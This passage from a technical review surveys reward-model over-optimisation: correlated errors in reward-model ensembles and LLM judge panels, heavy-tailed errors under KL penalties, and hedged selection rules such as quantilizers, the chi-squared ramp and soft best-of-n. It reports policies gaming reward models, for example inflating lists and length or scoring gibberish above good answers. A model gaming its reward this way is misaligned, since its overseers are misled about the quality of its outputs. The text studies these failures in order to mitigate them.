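| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2.0 |

With ten models, the estimate is 11 times too small. Increasing the ensemble to a hundred models barely improves the average score but makes the estimate 101 times too small.

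Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. If the true reward of every long answer were 2 points lower and each model's error on those answers were 2 points higher, the scores would be exactly the same. The scores therefore can't show whether the ensemble is right about long answers or every model overrates them. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

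#### Early experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported encouraging results. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a larger "gold" model supplied the true reward. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, choosing outputs by the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a variance penalty raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, the improvement was up to about 75%. With the mislabelled data, using the average alone still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not.

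Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with data from real people. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each one into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two built from different language models picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time.

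This variety improved the choice of summaries for Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble built on one original language model and to 90% for an ensemble built on five.

But reinforcement learning exploited errors that even the more varied ensembles shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes higher, so penalising disagreement would hardly have discouraged them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same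 wrong way when outputs move far from the training data. This is one argument for measuring how unusual an output is instead of how much the models disagree about it.

#### Models from different companies

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

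Two studies measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used preference pairs from RewardBench. Its open-weight panel had five models with two prompts each.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
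|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain: six frontier and five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The correlations are for whether a judge's verdict was wrong, so they don't translate directly into correlations between numerical scores. But they show that agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.39, any number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

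Less correlation between judges doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a weak judge can make different mistakes simply by making more of them. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence from panels that mixed frontier and open-weight judges, and they say in their introduction that these panels were also the most accurate. That was true on a safety dataset, but on RewardBench the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the three frontier judges 93.3%.

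Using different kinds of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialised decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average rating from four evaluators based on different language models. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ratings kept rising.

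### Errors common to all candidates and errors in one group

An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change the ranking. But if every reward model scores only the long or flattering answers 2 points too high, those answers can rank above better ones, and averaging the models doesn't remove the error.

Errors and differences that affect whole prompts also make reward models harder to test. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-four with this judge achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. A developer who wants to measure the errors that affect selection should therefore compare answers to the same prompt.

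Suppose two long answers and two short ones all have the same score. Each score has an independent error with a variance of 1, and the reward models also misjudge the value of length by an unknown amount with a variance of 3, which affects both long answers equally. The total probability that Markowitz allocation gives to the long answers depends on what the developer knows:

| What the developer knows | Probability of a long answer |
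|---|---|
| Only the disagreement within an ensemble that shares the length error | 50% |
| Each answer's full error variance, but not the correlation | 20% |
| The full error covariance | 12.5% |

An ensemble that shares the error therefore provides no protection against it. RAPO has the same weakness when its variances come from such an ensemble. The example also assumes that the length error is as likely to be negative as positive. If the developer knows that the models overrate long answers by 2 points on average, they should subtract 2 points from those answers' scores and use the covariance to describe only the remaining uncertainty.

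Human ratings can reveal errors shared by a whole group of answers. Suppose a developer has people rate 200 long and 200 short answers, and the difference between the score and the rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The estimate of how much the score overrates long answers relative to short ones then has a standard error of 0.15, which is small enough to detect a bias of half a point. But the developer must already suspect that length matters, and the result may not apply to the much longer answers that strong selection on the score can find.

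Noise in the ratings causes another problem. If a rating is too low by 1 point, every reward model appears to overrate that answer by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent rating noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. They propose getting two independent ratings of each answer, calculating the models' errors relative to each rating, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The noise then averages out, provided that the two ratings don't share errors with each other or with the reward models. Ratings from two similar language models would probably fail this condition. The method recovered the correct variance in simulations, but the researchers didn't have suitable ratings to test it on real data.

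Average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes are concentrated in a few vulnerable judges, average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. They designed one rule that discounts agreement between correlated judges and another that counts only supporters outside the vulnerable group. Neither rule was best in both situations. When they used a small labelled sample to choose between these rules and ordinary majority voting on eight other datasets, the procedure chose majority voting every time.

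### Lessons from finance

Investors have used estimated covariances for more than half a century, often with disappointing results. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the main problem with Markowitz optimisation is its tendency "to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". An asset gets too much weight if its expected return is overestimated or its risk is underestimated, so the optimiser favours the assets that errors most improve on paper. Without constraints, the result can be worse than weighting every asset equally. Kritzman called this account hype in a 2006 article, and Michaud replied in *Comment on* (2019).

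Suppose ten reward models score 100 AI outputs, with independent errors of equal variance σ². The developer has to estimate the 5,050 distinct entries of the covariance matrix from 1,000 scores. With so few models, some mixture of outputs almost certainly gets the same average score from all ten, even without negative probabilities, so its estimated error variance is zero. A very cautious Markowitz allocation chooses the highest-scoring mixture of this kind. That mixture contains at most ten outputs, so its true error variance is at least σ²/10, compared with σ²/100 if all 100 outputs had equal probability.

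Some of this sensitivity is harmless. If two paraphrases have almost the same true reward, a badly estimated correlation may put all their probability on the worse one, but the user loses very little. Errors in the estimates do more harm when they make one group of answers seem much more reliable than another.

#### Equal weights

Noguer i Alonso cites a 2009 paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal for the finding that simple rules such as equal weighting are hard to beat on new data. Equal weights don't depend on any estimates, so they avoid estimation error. Noguer i Alonso also proves that they are optimal for an investor whose beliefs would be unchanged if any two assets swapped names.

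This finding doesn't carry over directly to AI outputs. An investor who weights assets equally still earns their average return. But choosing with equal probability among fresh samples from a model is the same as sampling once, so the designer would lose the whole benefit of selection. The scores also give the designer a reason to treat candidates differently. A closer equivalent is to rank the candidates by score and choose with equal probability among the best few, as a quantilizer does with a batch of samples.

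Equal weighting makes more sense for the reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five reward models in best-of-32 on school mathematics problems. The ordinary average selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Weighting by error covariance, using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each reached 10.8%, and the best single model reached 7.5%. None of these differences from the average was statistically significant, but the test was weak because the language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt and the comparison used 120 prompts. Kohli similarly found that weighting judges by accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating their error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

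#### Shrinking the covariance matrix

A popular remedy in finance is to replace the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one, such as a matrix in which every pair of assets has the same correlation. This adds some bias but removes much of the noise. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021), among others, found that it improves performance.

For AI outputs, the extreme case is instructive. If every candidate has error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, Markowitz allocation gives candidate i a probability of

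1/N + (mᵢ − m̄)/(gσ²(1 − ρ)),

where m̄ is the average estimated reward, as long as no probability would be negative. This is the ramp, and the developer needs only one number, gσ²(1 − ρ), instead of a whole matrix. Moderate shrinkage falls between the ramp and the allocation based on the raw estimates. It would be a sensible default for an ensemble, because it preserves large differences in reliability while discounting small ones.

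But shrinkage reduces only sampling noise. Investors observe actual returns, including any shock that hits every asset, so a longer history gives them a better estimate of shared risk. An ensemble's disagreement is more like the spread of analysts' forecasts, which can be narrow even when all the analysts are wrong. Adding reward models to the ensemble gives a more precise estimate of their disagreement but no information about the errors they all make.

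#### Using fewer candidates

Another remedy is to optimise over fewer assets. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) calculate how many assets an investor should include when expected returns and covariances are estimated from a limited sample. Each extra asset offers another opportunity but adds quantities to estimate. For typical correlations between shares, the best number is slightly below half the number of observations, or just under 60 assets for ten years of monthly returns. In tests on seven datasets with around 100 assets each, choosing the number this way beat using every asset in almost 90% of the cases they considered. The gains were especially large when they also shrank the covariance matrix.

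Each reward model in an ensemble provides one observation of the scores, so the same rule would allow only about four candidates for an ensemble of ten. The comparison is loose, because Lassance and colleagues allow short sales and a riskless asset, whereas the probabilities assigned to candidates can't be negative, which already limits some estimation errors. It still suggests that ten reward models are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for a hundred candidates. Shortlisting the candidates with the highest scores would make the matrix smaller, but it would also favour candidates with overestimated scores.

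Grouping the candidates may work better. A developer who sorts answers into short, long and flattering ones has only six variances and covariances to estimate, and can estimate them from labelled answers to thousands of prompts. These estimates would include errors that all the reward models share, as long as the labels come from people or another source that doesn't make the same mistakes.

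## What happens when a few errors are very large?

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every output and badly wrong on a few, and selecting for high estimated reward tends to favor those few. A variance estimated from ordinary outputs may not reflect these errors at all. The harm they do depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

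### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. For a standard normal error, a value above 6 is about 1.4 million times rarer than a value above 3. If the probability of exceeding x is instead x⁻³, a power law with exponent 3, a value above 6 is only eight times rarer than a value above 3.

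When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is weak evidence about the true reward. Under this power law, an extra point of true reward makes an output only 37% more likely to score above 10 and 3% more likely to score above 100. With standard normal errors, the same extra point makes a score above 10 about 15,000 times more likely.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" differently, to mean that many outputs score near the maximum. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so their results don't address errors of unlimited size.

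### A high score at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when scores have a heavy upper tail. For any target average score, some policy exceeds it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down everything else. The average score rises by at least about c, because scores above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL cost is roughly

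(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises. For the power law with exponent 3 and c = 10, the policy at t = 1,000 raises the probability of a score above t from one in a billion to 1%. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, a gain of about 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

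If the true reward has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy then has a very large estimated reward but no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

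The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could still bring a true gain. In the comments on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader objects that scores large enough to change a policy so much would be easy to spot as outliers during training. The person who replied accepts much of this but worries about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. The problem would be harder to detect from the finished policy's outputs alone, since the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time.

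### Raising the threshold

The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Suppose a rule returns a random output among those that score above t, and the designer keeps raising t, which makes the rule a quantilizer with q shrinking to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average if the error is independent of the true reward, has a sufficiently heavier tail, and is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed). If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward rises without limit.

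El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how the average true reward changes as selection gets stricter, for true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises and then drops sharply to where it started, even when the standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 of that of the true rewards.

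As a rough guide, they suggest that the decline can begin once q falls below the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of the true rewards. A correlation of 0.99 between score and true reward would justify selecting the top 14% but no smaller fraction, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This guide is too strict when true rewards also follow a power law. In one such example, where the true rewards had a thinner tail than the errors, the decline began only when q was around one in four million.

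In their numerical results for log-normal errors, the average true reward rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues also covers log-normal errors, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

A fixed q still limits the harm, because the quantilizer's bound of k/q requires only that the average error k be finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed distributions. In the example with t = 1,000, the KL-penalised policy made the extreme scores ten million times more likely, but a 0.1-quantilizer could make them at most ten times more likely. The forum post also notes that capping the density ratio gives a positive true gain even with heavy-tailed errors.

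### When the variance is infinite or uninformative

If the errors follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, their average is finite but their variance is infinite. Markowitz's penalty is then infinite for any allocation that includes such an error, and the chi-squared rule guarantees nothing, because its bound depends on the average squared error. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the average error.

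With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite as well, and diversification can increase risk. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces this finding to work by Fama in 1965. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes a proof that, for independent Pareto losses with infinite mean, diversification makes a loss above any given size more likely. By contrast, diversification makes finite-mean losses less spread out, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). For one infinite-mean distribution, the one-sided stable distribution with index 1/2, the average of ten independent losses has the same distribution as ten times a single loss.

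Reward models produce finite scores, so their errors have a finite variance. But the variance may depend almost entirely on outputs that the designer has never seen. If one output in 1,000 has a huge error and the rest have none, a designer who checks 500 outputs at random has a 61% chance of finding no error.

### One flawed output in a thousand

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless but gives it the top score. The other scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table compares four rules that would all have an average squared density ratio of about 10 without the flaw. It shows how often each rule returns the flawed output as the false score rises, with β held constant.

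| Rule | Flaw scores 1 | Flaw scores 1.2 | Flaw scores 3 | Flaw scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-19 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chi-squared ramp, β = 0.0089 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 24% | 100% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.05 | 2.0% | 52% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The quantilizer makes the flawed output ten times as likely, and best-of-19 returns it whenever it appears among the 19 draws. Neither result depends on how far the false score is ahead of the others, but the ramp gives the output more weight as its score rises. When the flaw scores 1, it is about 0.13 above the ramp's threshold, and dividing by β gives a density ratio of 15. When it scores 3, the threshold rises slightly to 0.88, and the density ratio is (3 − 0.88)/0.0089, or about 238.

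When the flaw's score rises from 1 to 3, the ramp's average true reward falls from 0.94 to 0.73, while the quantilizer's stays at 0.94. The quantilizer's choice doesn't depend on the size of a lead, so it also gains less when the lead is real. If the top output's true reward were 3, the ramp would average 1.45 and the quantilizer only 0.97.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. The least acceptable one has a probability of 2% but the highest reward, and exponential weighting shifts probability towards it.

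A designer who knew about the larger error could adjust the ramp. At a coverage of 10, the β that Huang and colleagues recommend for a known average squared error would rise to about 0.03, and the ramp would return the flawed output 7.5% of the time. Knowing which output had the large error would help more. If the designer gave the flawed output 16 times the error variance that the ramp assumes, its probability would fall from 24% to 1.5%.

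### Limiting the density ratio

With a fixed β, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. A fixed limit on the divergence is safer. If the average squared density ratio can't exceed 10, no rule can return the flawed output more than 9.6% of the time, however high its score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, but limiting only the KL divergence to that value would allow a rule to return the flawed output up to 43% of the time.

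Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that connects these cases. The divergence of order α averages the density ratio raised to the power α under the reference policy, takes the logarithm, and divides by α − 1. Orders 1 and 2 correspond to the KL and chi-squared penalties, as in Hsu and colleagues' family, and infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. For a fixed budget, the best density ratio is proportional to

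max(0, s − λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

At order α = 2, the weights form the ramp. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the weights above the threshold flatten out, as in a quantilizer. With budgets matched to the 0.1-quantilizer, the flaw appears at most 3.2% of the time at order 4 and at most 1% at infinite order.

The researchers tested these penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made the scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it usually rose and levelled off under penalties of order 2 to 10. The results were similar when the scores weren't artificially stretched and a policy instead learned to exploit a reward model's own weaknesses.

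The comparison somewhat favours the higher orders, because every penalty used the same coefficient, β = 1. A higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so some of the stability may come from a larger penalty. The theorems also limit only the growth of the estimated reward, and don't show that the true reward improves. Raising the scores to powers didn't change their ranking, so a quantilizer or best-of-n would have chosen the same outputs either way.

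### Bounding the scores

Another remedy is to limit the scores. In the rare-flaw example, capping every score at 1 would bring the ramp's probability of choosing the flaw back to 1.5%. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards. If scores lie between 0 and R, the ramp's density ratio can't greatly exceed R/β, so their algorithm already limits this ratio, though the limit rises with R.

A smooth alternative is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that levels off for very high and very low values. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies it to the difference between an output's score and a reference answer's score, then averages the results over several reference answers. For a reward model trained on comparisons, each result is the predicted probability that people would prefer the output to that reference answer. Once that probability is near 1, a higher score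 barely increases the reward.

The limit has to apply to each score. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors still remove almost all the true gain if a designer instead applies a bounded function to the average score and adds a KL penalty. Rare extreme scores can raise the average enough to bring the function close to its upper limit, and the best way to improve the objective further is then to shrink the KL divergence toward zero.

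Replacing scores with ranks discards the size of any outlier. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher. The new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original tail. Even exponential weights would then return an output with the flaw only about 2% of the time. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) converts ranks within a training group to the matching values of a normal distribution, so no response in a group of 16 can score above 1.86.

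In group-based training, an outlier also raises the average for the whole group, as in Pan and colleagues' example. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) measured this by changing one reward in a group of 16 by up to 16 standard deviations. At the largest change, the ordinary average moved by 1 standard deviation and a robust average by 0.06.

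These remedies discard information about how much better one output is than another. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that shrinks extreme gaps but preserves smaller differences between responses to the same prompt. Bounded scores are also risky when true rewards have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if the designer clipped its rewards.

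Capping or ranking the rewards removes a flawed output's large lead but still leaves it in first place. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the best outputs do by far the most damage. When the reward model was wrong about these outputs, results could look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. An accurate ranking of the best outputs was enough for effective training.

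### Errors that search and training find

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in ordinary samples. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. For 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, the evidence was ambiguous. The best sequence they found by searching directly for high scores was only about 1.9 points above the language model's average. Returning it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the language model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out much larger errors.

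Later work found some very large errors in reward models. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report that a leading reward model gives random gibberish low scores, but scores gibberish from a model trained against it higher than GPT-5's answers. Testing a reward model on random samples can therefore make it look much safer than it is under optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says more generally that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards differences in quality that the scorer can't detect.

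Errors found this way are not independent of the true reward, so light tails no longer guarantee a gain. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet however high the score threshold is set, the average true reward of the outputs that pass it never rises much above 1. Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because between −1 and 1 a higher true reward still makes it easier to pass the threshold. They suspect that some kind of dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline even though reward models seem to have light tails.

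Selection can also be worse than no selection when errors depend on the true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies true rewards that are never negative and average 1, with power-law errors that tend to be largest where the true reward is smallest. If the probability of an error above x is x⁻², selecting only scores above 100 reduces the average true reward to about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of x⁻³, the average falls to about 0.000001, because large errors are then even more closely associated with low true rewards.

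El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case that undermines weighting by variance. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, but their tails are heavier where the true reward is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls without limit. Because the variances are equal, even a designer who knew them exactly would have no reason to weight the outputs differently.

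A quantilizer's guarantee requires the reference policy to stay the same, though it doesn't require independence. In the rare-flaw example, the 1% figure depends on the flaw appearing once in 1,000 draws. If a developer trains the model against the same reward model and uses the result as the new reference policy, the flaw may become much more common. Once it appears in one output in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer returns a flawed output every time. The developer would need to estimate k again from the trained model's outputs, or keep the original model as the reference policy.

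## What have tests of hedged selection found?

Researchers have tested several rules that rely less on the top score than best-of-n does. Some spread probability over several candidates, while others lower suspicious scores and then return a single candidate. Many tests use questions with known answers, so accuracy serves as the true reward.

### The chi-squared ramp

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism, their algorithm for sampling from the chi-squared ramp. It is closer to Markowitz allocation than the other rules in this section are.

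The tasks were GSM8K (about 1,000 school mathematics problems), 512 competition problems from MATH, and about 200 university-level mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam. Language models wrote about 20,000 answers to each question. The researchers drew 50 random subsets of these answers, applied both selection rules to every subset, and averaged the accuracy.

With the smallest reward model, OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew, even though the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. The ramp's accuracy didn't fall, and the scores of its answers stopped rising beyond a certain n.

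The table compares the two rules at n = 8,192 for four reward models, ordered from smallest to largest. The second column gives the change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single sample. The last two columns count how often each rule was more accurate across 11 combinations of language model and task, with one tie for OASST.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy, ramp / best-of-n | Ramp ahead | Best-of-n ahead |
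|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% / −12% | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-RM | +25% / +22% | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-RM | +57% / +58% | 4 | 7 |
| ARMO-RM | +53% / +64% | 4 | 7 |

Many individual differences are within the margin of error, but the ramp won almost every comparison with the two smaller reward models, and best-of-n won most of those with the two larger ones. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately, and ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a right answer. With such a reward model, taking the top-scoring answer would always succeed given enough draws, so hedging only lowers accuracy.

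The 11-point gap for ARMO-RM is still surprising, because the ramp should approximate best-of-n when its penalty β is small enough. The researchers reported the best β they tried for each combination, so they probably didn't try values small enough for a reward model this accurate.

The comparison also favours the ramp because best-of-n had to use n = 8,192 everywhere. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well as the ramp. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts this for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades, such as proofs judged step by step, but they didn't test one. They also ran a small trial on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, but the results were too noisy to show which rule did better.

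The ramp mainly helped by making a large n less dangerous. For Mistral-7B, it over-optimised less than best-of-n across a wide range of β, although avoiding over-optimisation completely usually required tuning. A developer has to tune either n or β, and tuning either one requires some data on the true reward. But after choosing β, the developer can draw as many answers as the budget allows.

### Why best-of-n peaks

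In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues explain the rise and fall of best-of-n in terms of score percentiles. Let v(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

∫ v(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

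As n grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. If v decreases there, best-of-n gets worse once n is large enough.

In one example, an output at quantile u of the estimated reward has true reward v(u), which is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled so that its highest value is 1. The true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to 0 at the top. A single draw has an average true reward of 0.19. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie for the highest average, 0.68, while best-of-80 averages 0.32.

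The paper's main theorem, called the inevitability of reward hacking, is weaker than its name suggests. As n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, and it can reverse from falling to rising. The average declines at large n only if v falls near the top.

Even this claim is too strong, because the theorem allows any bounded, non-negative v. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1% have a true reward of 1, and all others have 0. The average true reward is 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.07 for best-of-30 and 0.99 for best-of-5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if v has a single peak, as in the paper's example.

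### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(hsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score and h sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. At h = 0, every candidate is equally likely, which is the same as sampling once. As h grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. Its weights have the same exponential form as those that are optimal under a KL penalty, with h = 1/β, but they apply to a finite batch.

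Best-of-Poisson hedges by varying the number of draws. It takes one draw plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the output with the highest score. The density ratio at percentile u is

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)).

The ratio never exceeds μ + 1, the average number of draws, so Best-of-Poisson has the same worst-case limit on hidden harm as best-of-n with that many draws. For a given average score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. Best-of-n is already close to that minimum, so Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number.

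#### Setting the hedge

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, chooses n, h or μ in three steps:

1. Collect outputs for which both the reward model's score and the true reward are available.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. Find the setting at which a slight increase in selection strength no longer changes the average true reward.

In soft best-of-n, making the choice sharper moves probability towards candidates with higher scores. This helps as long as true reward and score covary positively among the candidates, weighted by their chances of selection. The third step therefore looks for the sharpness at which that covariance, averaged over batches, reaches zero. The researchers had numerical trouble with this version. HedgeTune can also stop at the wrong setting if the average true reward switches between rising and falling more than once.

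The method needs true rewards only for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that would take too much compute to run on every output. Calibration would not correct any errors that the stronger model or judge shares with the reward model used to select outputs.

A developer could also use the same pairs of scores and true rewards to estimate v(u), then return the candidate whose percentile has the highest average true reward. In the example above, this would mean choosing the candidate nearest the 92nd percentile, which gives an average true reward close to 1 when there are many candidates. The best quantilizer, which samples from roughly the top 13%, gives 0.80, the best ramp 0.75 and the best choice of n 0.68. But estimating the whole curve takes more data than tuning one number, and the curve may vary between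 prompts.

#### Tests on language models

In the first test, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's score served as the true reward, and the researchers created a flawed proxy by reversing the order of the top-scoring summaries. They measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because the researchers had placed the flaw among the top-scoring summaries, some hedging was bound to help.

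The second test was more realistic. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled using the true reward. In half the cases, they gave a quarter of the comparisons random labels. They repeated each training run with four random seeds, then scored the responses to 800 prompts.

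Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. As in the tests of the ramp, hedging protected against too large an n but did not clearly beat best-of-n at its best n. Over-optimisation was more common with noisy labels and with less training data. For some reward models, selection lowered the true reward from the start, so choosing at random worked best. For others, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose at large n.

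This variety is a reason to examine a reward model before choosing a hedge. *Whether or Where?* describes an audit that looks at errors among the top-scoring outputs, because average accuracy mostly reflects outputs that best-of-n would never return. If the audit finds a problem, the paper recommends a rank-based version of soft best-of-n.

### Penalising unusual answers

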